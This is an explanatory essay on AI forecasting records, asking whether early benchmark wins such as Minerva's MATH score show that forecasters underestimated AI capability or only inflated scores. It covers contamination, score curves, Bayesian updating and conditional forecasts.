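# Whether early benchmark wins show that forecasters underestimated AI capability

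## What did forecasters predict about AI benchmarks, and how far off were they?

Since 2021, several research groups have asked people to forecast how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems would score on standard tests, and the systems have often reached the predicted scores years early. This is usually taken to show that the forecasters underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, draws that conclusion about both AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, treats the misses as part of a pattern more than ten years old. Critics object that scores overstate capability, meaning what a system can do across the whole range of tasks that a test represents. They argue that test questions leak into the text that systems learn from, that the tests are narrow,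 and that systems with high scores do worse at real work. If the critics are right, a forecaster could underestimate the scores and still have judged the technology correctly. Settling the question requires knowing what the forecasters predicted. Their record includes one very large underestimate, several moderate ones, some good forecasts and one overestimate.

### Benchmarks and probability forecasts

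A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is the share of tasks it gets right under stated conditions, such as whether it may use a calculator or try each question more than once.

Most of the early record concerns two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MATH contains problems from mathematics contests for the best high-school students, and a system has to produce each answer itself. Its creators also gave it to computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%, and someone with expert knowledge of every subject would score about 90%.

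MMLU and MATH both looked hard when they were released. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 44% on MMLU, and the best system on MATH scored about 7%. The MATH paper reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and said that substantial progress would probably require new algorithms as well as larger models. In a 2023 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper read this as a sign that even the people closest to the test thought it would stay difficult for a while.

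The contests described here asked forecasters for a probability distribution because a single predicted score doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Each forecaster spread 100% of probability over the possible scores, putting more where they thought the result was likelier to fall. The median is the score that splits this distribution in half, and it is usually what people quote as "the forecast". A percentile shows where the actual result fell in the distribution. If the result was at the 41st percentile, the forecaster had put 41% of the probability on lower scores and 59% on higher ones, and so had expected a slightly higher score. If it was at the 99th percentile, the forecaster had put only 1% on higher scores, and so had considered a score that high very unlikely.

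Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their probabilities imply. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters will see one result in twenty land above their 95th percentile, so a single such result does not show that their forecasts were poor. A much higher rate would count against them.

### The contest of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose group had released MATH, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between sixty and seventy people took part. Later accounts often call them superforecasters, a term for generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, but Hypermind let anyone sign up. Participants forecast the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2, in which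 a system has to recognise what happens in short video clips, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, in which it has to classify small pictures subtly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

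Retellings tend to omit the bottom row. Planned Obsolescence, for instance, discusses only MATH and MMLU. But the row matters to the claim that forecasters underestimated AI, because the same people, in the same contest, expected too much progress in making image recognition withstand attack. Their large errors concerned language models, whereas a general tendency to underestimate AI would have shown up in all four rows.

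On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two or more results outside such intervals only about 5% of the time. But large language models produced both the MATH and MMLU scores, so the two misses were related and their number is weaker evidence than it seems. The size of the MATH miss is harder to dismiss. The forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but models reached the level forecast for 2025 in 2022, the first year of the forecast.

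Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. It came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Until then the best published score had stayed at about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a mild overestimate. Steinhardt thought the timing was a coincidence. The timing partly excuses the forecasters, since nobody can fairly blame them for failing to name the day. But their distribution gave almost no probability to a jump of any kind, even though few teams had yet made a serious attempt at MATH, which was a reason for wide uncertainty. Scores had also jumped on LAMBADA, an older test in which a system supplies the last word of a passage, rising from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

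Some of the forecasting error came from the contest's design. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which forced some to sound surer than they were. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who had published his own predictions, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. The prizes were also small, averaging about $20 per person for each question, so participants may not have tried very hard.

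Steinhardt could check whether low pay or restrictive software explained the forecasters' errors. He had also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software that accepted any distribution. Their forecast was still much too low. They gave about a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be below the 50.3% that Minerva reached.

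AI researchers may have been surprised too, as is usually assumed, but the evidence for this forecasting round is thin. No researcher is known to have registered a forecast in advance. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the Hypermind figure for 2025 struck him as startlingly high, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These recollections suggest that researchers were surprised, but they are not forecasts that can be scored.

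### The forecasts for 2023

After the surprise, Steinhardt began publishing his own forecasts. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his July 2022 predictions with crowd forecasts from Hypermind and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. By the deadline of 30 June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus had predicted slightly higher scores than he had on both, and he judged its forecasts to be slightly better than his.

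Hypermind's forecasters did worse than Steinhardt, although their question closed a month later and they could have read his published reasoning. On MATH, the result fell within their range, which was narrower than his, so they deserve more credit there. On MMLU, it fell far outside their range. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two published systems, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already get about 74.2%. One participant suspected that the site's chart of current scores pulled less informed forecasters' estimates down. The same participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public and did not forecast on the question for that reason. Some apparent failures to foresee progress therefore happen because forecasters don't know what a company has already done.

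*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023 and that experts did so even more, but the percentiles it cites don't support this. A result at the 41st percentile means the forecast was slightly too high, and Steinhardt concluded that experts had now done better than generalists, the reverse of his impression a year before. He suspected that effort explained much of the change, because his earlier impression of experts came from hallway chats, while the new forecasts were formal and had a little money at stake. He conceded that two results are a small sample, but a person who knew the field and had just been surprised was able to forecast the next year's scores quite well.

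The official scores also depended on decisions about which methods counted, so forecasters had to guess at those decisions as well as at technical progress. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also included a method that raised the score by about ten points, but the contest excluded it because it involved forbidden training data. A few weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, and readers of Steinhardt's evaluation argued over whether a score achieved with a built-in calculator should count.

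### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger and more formal exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Most of the questions dealt with pandemics, nuclear war, climate and AI over long periods, but some had answers by 2025, including questions about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on long passages. Participants also predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025.

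The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what in fact happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

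The experts did better on every line of the table, and multiplying each group's four probabilities puts the experts about sixty-five times ahead. That comparison would be fair only if the four outcomes were unrelated. The same wave of better language models produced all four, so the table is closer to evidence of one good forecast than of four. For the same reason, the underestimate is real, but the benchmarks are not independent evidence of it.

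Not knowing about Minerva explains part of the superforecasters' error, but only at the start. Steinhardt found that in the first stage, when the typical participant answered in July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, less than five points above the result Google had just published. The experts avoided this mistake, possibly because they happened to hear of the result in time. By the last stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant had cited the gap between 50.3% and 12.7% as a warning. But when Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with those on Metaculus in August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 25% chance that the MATH score would. Everyone had had months to learn about Minerva by then, so the remaining gap must come from the superforecasters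 expecting too little further progress.

The experts' mistake was different. They gave too narrow a range, which Steinhardt attributed to lack of practice. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. Though that difference was small, Metaculus put the chance of a result above the experts' 95th percentile at 15%, and above his at 7%.

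The tournament's wider results make it harder to blame the AI misses on poor forecasters. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Both groups also expected too much of climate technology, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology does not explain why they underestimated language models. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

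Forecasters look worse when compared with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend in a straight line. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than the typical member's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it showed no advantage over the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The trend rule would still have missed the jump on MATH. The record score hardly moved between August 2021 and the day before Minerva appeared, and a straight line through it would have predicted a score of about 7%.

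The report also found no link between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives no reason to trust forecasters who gave AI disaster a high probability over those who gave it a low one, or vice versa.

### Forecasts since 2025

MATH and MMLU are no longer useful as forecasting targets. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, note that leading models score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves little to predict. Newer forecasting exercises use harder tests and collect forecasts more often. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines 69 resolved questions from that tournament. The AI Digest later ran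 a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. The most systematic effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who answer a survey every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

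The LEAP panel has already underestimated progress on one benchmark, a set of competitive programming problems that its makers keep renewing so that systems are less likely to have seen the answers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark in 2025 and reported that the best model, without outside tools and with one attempt at each problem, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in later years. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

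The median forecast for 2030 was reached about five years early. Exceeding a median is unremarkable by itself, since half of all results should. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress, and it links this result to the misses on MATH and MMLU. As with Minerva, a single release exceeded the forecast, and the panel could not have known the result. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, had expected at least 60% by 2030.

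The 33% score comes from a set of only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the median forecast amounted to two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. With so few problems, a system that solves five might have an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, and the bottom of that range is barely above what the panel expected for 2026. A reader of the Institute's post also pointed out that when the survey opened, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 had added two to that combined total, which is a good reason not to read the move from one problem to five as a fivefold leap in ability. The 2026 forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score of a single system, and it will resolve at 33% or more even if later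 sets of problems prove harder.

Most of LEAP's other benchmark questions ask about dates still in the future, so early results can show that a median forecast was too low but not that it was accurate. For FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics days to solve, Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 75% by 2030 from experts and 50% from the public. A score above 75% before then would show that the experts' median was too low. The panel has since also forecast how long a task AI systems can complete, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) discusses.

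ForecastBench compares how accurately AI systems predict events with how accurately superforecasters did in 2024. Early in 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters had been too cautious about MATH, but here they expected the fastest progress of the three groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns against reading this as enthusiasm. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but it draws on the reasons the panel gave. Several superforecasters expected an early win because of how the test works. The superforecasters' score stays fixed while new AI systems try to beat it every two weeks, so one might eventually do so by luck. Many of the questions also concern weather,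 sport and share prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgement.

By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, two years before the date that the most optimistic group had given for overtaking them. The LEAP question remains formally open because AI has not yet beaten the superforecasters. The claim that AI has matched them has also met an objection much like the one the superforecasters had raised. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that as of 11 August, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

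## Can a forecaster be wrong about the score and right about capability?

A forecast about AI can concern a score, a capability or an effect on the world, and people arguing about forecasters often switch between them. Minerva's 50.3% on MATH, for example, is a score. Its capability is what it could do across contest mathematics in general, including problems not on the test. Its effect on the world is what resulted from people using it, which depends on how many people used it as well as on how good it was.

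Anyone can check a score forecast against a published number on a fixed date. Impact forecasts can be checked too, if someone keeps the statistics. Capability forecasts are harder to check, because no test contains the whole range of tasks in question. People have to infer capability from scores or from what systems do outside tests, and they disagree about the inference.

A crowd can forecast a benchmark score accurately and still be badly wrong about AI's impact. Epoch AI found an example in the AI Digest's survey about 2025, which 421 people answered. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Critics of the usual reading of the MATH and MMLU misses need a different kind of example,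 in which the forecaster gets the score wrong and the capability right.

### The objection in premises

Their argument runs as follows.

1. The score beat the forecast.
2. The excess came from something other than capability, such as leaked questions, training aimed at the test or faulty marking.
3. Therefore the score did not refute the forecaster's view of capability.

The first premise is true of both MATH and MMLU. The second is an empirical claim. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH and the forecast was 12.7%, so to close that gap, about three in four of its correct answers would have to reflect no general ability to solve such problems. On MMLU, where the result was 67.5% and the forecast 57.1%, the same would have to be true of only about 15% of the correct answers. Both shares would be somewhat smaller if the result only had to fall within the forecasters' 90% interval. A modest leak of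 test questions could therefore explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH.

Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. A view that a score failed to refute may still be false, so other evidence has to show that it was true. The objection also needs the unstated premise that the forecasters' low numbers came from low estimates of capability. They were forecasting scores, and a sensible score forecast combines a guess about what systems will be able to do with a guess about how far developers will raise the score by other means. The objection therefore doesn't help a forecaster who had no particular view of capability and simply didn't know how developers beat tests.

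A forecaster who expected leaks and test-specific training to inflate scores should have predicted higher scores, so a low forecast is hard to credit to scepticism about benchmarks. The objection that the gains were hollow can defend only a forecaster who was realistic about capability but didn't anticipate the inflation. That forecaster still made a mistake about AI development, though not the one people usually allege.

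There is little evidence of whether the forecasters of 2021 fit this description. Hypermind asked them only for numbers, so hardly any of them recorded what they thought the scores would mean. But the remark to Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless did express a view about capability, and Steinhardt (2022) admitted in *AI forecasting one year in* that he had been somewhat worried about the same thing.

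A reader of that post described the evidence forecasters had: GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had scored below 15% in nearly every subject and at nearly every level of difficulty, even after extra training for the task. Those scores fit a model that does not understand the questions, but they fit equally well a model that understands many of them and is too weak at basic arithmetic to finish any. A score of 50% was a long way off under the first explanation but might have been one improvement away under the second. A forecaster who had not chosen between these explanations had no settled view of capability that the objection could defend.

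The 2025 survey is more informative because a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI traced the low forecasts to two reasons. Some respondents said the tasks were hard, which is a claim about capability. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would draw scrutiny by suggesting that their models could carry out cyberattacks. These respondents could have thought the models very capable and still forecast a low score, so their error doesn't show whether they underestimated capability.

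Some respondents forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, partly because many companies tune their models for that benchmark. Someone who thinks benchmark gains overstate capability should reason this way, and where this distrust influenced forecasts, it raised them. The median forecast was 88%, higher than the best score of 80.9%.

### Two forecasters who disagree about what scores mean

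Eli Lifland later called his 2021 MATH forecast "quite poor". He went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. By 2025 his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, was around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, expects a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he gave a median of about twenty years for AI to automate all the work that people can do remotely.

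A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, if he also thinks the scores are a poor measure of the distance left. Epoch AI uses Erdil and Lifland to illustrate this, because a crucial difference between them is how well they think scores measure that distance. Erdil's longer timeline to AGI therefore doesn't imply that he expects scores to rise slowly.

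Early in 2025, Lifland thought it about as likely as not that AI would saturate RE-Bench by the end of the year. The benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems, such as making code run faster, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. Lifland then listed the gaps between saturating RE-Bench and greatly speeding up AI research. Real projects take longer, give poorer feedback and involve much larger codebases, and AI would also have to become cheaper or faster than the people it replaced. He estimated how long each gap would take to close, and thought it quite plausible that the speed-up would arrive by the end of 2028.

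Erdil could accept every score that Lifland predicted and still reject his estimate of the gaps, holding that they will take twenty years to close. Lifland called this estimate the most important step in the argument and a very uncertain one. He conceded that the data then available came nowhere near to refuting someone who expected the gaps to close slowly.

Erdil argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that people who extrapolate AI progress are really extrapolating how impressive the systems seem, without knowing how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs. He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten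 times faster at tasks such as researching a question online over many steps. A benchmark of short, self-contained problems would therefore favour computers, and their advantage would shrink as the tasks became more like an ordinary job.

Erdil proposes watching revenue instead. If sales at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, kept growing at the same exponential rate, they would match the world's total wages for remote work in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his estimate is twenty years.

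Erdil's position is coherent. Unlike someone making excuses after the fact, he said in advance which evidence he distrusts and which he would accept, so events can count against him. Some already have. Erdil had written that he would be surprised if the industry's revenue even doubled every year for the next eight years, and Epoch AI estimates that the three AI companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025. But one year can't settle a claim about eight, and Epoch AI's figure covers the sales of three AI companies, not Nvidia's.

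Lifland's side has moved a little towards Erdil's. In early 2025 Lifland had already said that timelines could be longer if current benchmarks are too remote from AGI for their trends to be informative, and he suggested looking at things like revenue in that case. His group, the AI Futures Project, had been predicting when AI would automate programming from the length of the coding tasks it can finish. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update: uplift and revenue* (2026), the group concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. The update adds revenue and uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work.

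The 2025 survey allows a rough check on whether a year of benchmark scores can be used to choose between such outlooks. Respondents said when they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who named a later date. But when Epoch AI compared the two groups' accuracy on the benchmark questions, it found only a tiny difference, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The group with later dates averaged +0.059 and the other −0.014, on a scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2. The year's benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the future.

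### Moving the goalposts

To many people this objection sounds like moving the goalposts, because the sceptic treats a test as the mark of real ability until a system passes it, and then says the test never measured much. One of Lifland's allies made this charge in an online debate about his argument. He said experts had repeatedly claimed that language models could not do some task without a fundamentally new method, and a year or two later the models were doing it. He wanted anyone who proposed a new missing ingredient to explain how to measure progress towards it. An opponent replied that a series of huge jumps in what computers can do need not lead to general intelligence. The opponent's example was search engines, which were such a jump but look even more impressive to someone who forgets that people wrote the text on the screen and that searching is only one kind of task.

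Both have a point, and we can judge a particular case by what the person said before the result. The best example for MATH is Steinhardt, who wrote in August 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half the problems right and "super-impressed" by one that got 80%. He doubted that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. Ten months later, Minerva passed 50%. This was real progress in capability by a standard Steinhardt had set before there was a result to defend or explain away. He could not then have called MATH a trivial test, and he did not try to.

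The remark has limits as a standard. Steinhardt was presumably imagining a system that worked out the answers, so if Minerva had been shown to have memorised them, he could have stopped being impressed without changing his standard. Erdil's complaint applies here too, because being impressed by a system doesn't establish what else it can do.

Another forecaster, who had published a prediction of when AI would pass 90% on MATH, gave a more cautious answer when asked about Minerva. They said the result had changed their mind significantly, but they wanted to see the scores on the hardest problems before deciding how impressive it was. It would be unfair to call this answer evasive, because they asked for specific evidence that somebody could provide and that could have gone either way. The same defence doesn't apply to a sceptic who changes standards after every result and never says what result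 would be enough.

The disagreement persists partly because the two sides use scores for different purposes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes a critic and a defender of benchmarks who are both right and never persuade each other. It cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. The interviewees all used benchmarks to compare models, but whether they thought a score was enough to base a decision on varied by setting. Minerva's result was strong evidence that it was better at such problems than earlier models. A forecaster's view of capability might concern that comparison or the further question of whether Minerva could be trusted with mathematics in general.

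### Does the shape of the curve explain the MATH miss?

Forecasters may have predicted the gain in ability roughly correctly and still underestimated the score, even if the correct answers reflected real ability. A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as systems improve, climbing slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. On the steep part, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score, which the forecasters may not have accounted for.

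A standard way to straighten an S-curve is to convert each score to log-odds. If *p* is the share of problems a system gets right, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A score of 50% becomes 0, lower scores become negative, and equal steps on the new scale multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

| MATH | Score | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
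|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in August 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | – | – |
| Forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| Result | 50.3% | 0.01 | 43.4 | 2.61 |

The actual gain was about seven and a half times the forecast gain in percentage points and nearly four times in log-odds. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. The curve explains a fair part of the apparent size of the miss, but a nearly fourfold error is still large.

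Converting scores to log-odds can also make a forecasting miss look slightly worse. On Cybench, the best score was 35% at the time of the survey, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The actual gain was 1.7 times the forecast gain in percentage points and 1.9 times in log-odds, because the log-odds scale gives more weight to points near the top of a test, which are harder to gain than points in the middle.

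The log-odds scale rests on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test, and MATH might violate it. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that many of a benchmark's tasks may be similarly difficult, in which case ten points gained early and ten gained late can represent very different amounts of progress. Mathematics may be especially prone to this, because a model that becomes reliable at two-digit arithmetic or elementary algebra can suddenly finish many problems that it could previously only start. The true curve for MATH could then be steeper than the log-odds scale allows, and the forecasters' error about ability smaller than fourfold. The curve would have to be about four times as steep over this range to remove the error altogether. A forecaster who had considered this possibility should also have given a much wider forecast, since a steep curve makes the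 date of a jump hard to predict.

### How far should a surprising score change anyone's mind?

In probability theory, a surprising score can be evidence about capability without being proof, although the objection treats it as worthless and the usual reading treats it as conclusive. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal its odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

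Suppose we start with even odds that forecasters underestimated capability. Even odds are not obviously unfair, because before the MATH result, an analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak signs that its users expected *more* progress than occurred. Three pieces of evidence then arrive: a surprisingly high score; an equally high score on a test written after the system was trained, so it cannot have learned the questions; and poor results at real work. All the likelihoods below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

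| Evidence | Probability if capability was underestimated | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Chance of underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Surprising score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Equally high fresh test | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| Poor results at real work | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 5.25 to 1 | 84% |

With these numbers, the surprising score alone moves the odds only to 2 to 1, because a system could also have reached that score without being more capable than forecasters expected. The fresh test moves the odds the most, since a system that had merely learned the old questions would probably fail it. Poor results at real work then lower the estimate, but it stays above where it began. Without the fresh test, the same poor results would leave the odds at 0.75 to 1, or 43%, slightly favoring the view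 that the forecasters were right about capability.

The objection disputes the figure of 0.4. A critic who says that hollow gains were to be expected is arguing for a figure closer to 0.8, and at 0.8 the surprising score would be no evidence at all. But a forecaster who believed this in 2021 would have thought high scores likely whatever happened to capability, and so would have forecast them.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. That is doubtful for the first two, because a new test may have the same format and topics as the old one, so that the same narrow training raises both scores. Suppose a system without the capability has already done well on the old test, and its chance of doing well on the new one is therefore 0.35 instead of 0.1. The second ratio drops from 7 to 2, and the final odds drop from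 5.25:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. A new test is stronger evidence when its format and topics also differ from those of the old one.

### Saying in advance what a score would mean

People would argue less about whether forecasters had changed their standards if forecasters recorded in advance what they would conclude from a given score. They can do this with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, piloted this method with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

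The main question was whether AI progress would become about three times faster before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines greater computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The participants judged whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They answered first without conditions, then assuming various results from tests of AI's ability to do AI research.

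| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the superforecasters would more than double their estimate, bringing it close to the experts'. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement on this question. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a person about a day, would change neither group's estimate much.

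One reason was that many participants already expected AI to max out RE-Bench by 2027, and an event that people expect cannot change their other beliefs much. The probability of B given A can never exceed the probability of B divided by the probability of A. A participant who gave the acceleration an 8% chance and a high RE-Bench score a 90% chance could therefore raise the 8% to at most about 9% after seeing the score.

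But some participants gave reasons related to the test itself. One of them put the chance of a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human results, at 50% or more. The rule would have let that person double their estimate of acceleration, but they expected developers to train to the test, perhaps unintentionally, because the tasks were few and did not change. They thought a system could score well this way without acquiring broad skill. Another doubted that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning. These forecasters predicted a high score and discounted it beforehand, as the objection's missing premise requires, whereas almost nobody did so for MATH.

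The groups still disagreed under some assumptions. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. METR presents the medians as suggestive only. They are fragile because the pilot had 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants' explanations also suggest that some of them understood the questions differently.

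The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI's impact. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected technical obstacles, physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes even if it did.

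## Did leaked test questions and faulty marking produce the early scores?

Leaked questions have raised scores on several benchmarks, and faulty marking has distorted others. Neither problem comes close to explaining the largest error in the forecasting record, which was for Minerva's score on MATH. Leakage could explain more of the smaller error on MMLU, and it makes recent programming scores hard to interpret. These explanations are weakest for mathematics olympiads, because the organisers write new problems every year.

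### How questions leak

Language models learn from text that developers collect from the internet, where benchmark questions also circulate. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, answers or close copies end up in that text. In the simplest case, the text includes the test word for word. Developers can delete documents that share long runs of words with a test, but this misses paraphrases and forum posts that work through a solution without quoting the question. The text may also contain so many near-identical problems that the model learns a recipe and applies it where it doesn't fit. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, also count it as contamination when developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on the test. This inflates the score even though the model never trains on the questions.

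Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for indirect evidence that test questions leaked. They can write a new test as hard as the old one and compare a model's scores on the two, or compare its results on contests held before and after its release. They can also change the numbers or conditions in known questions so that a memorised answer is wrong. These comparisons estimate how many points the leak added, provided the new questions are no harder than the old ones. Another method is to give a model a fragment of a question and see whether it recites the rest. This can prove that the model saw the question, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result.

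### New questions of the same difficulty

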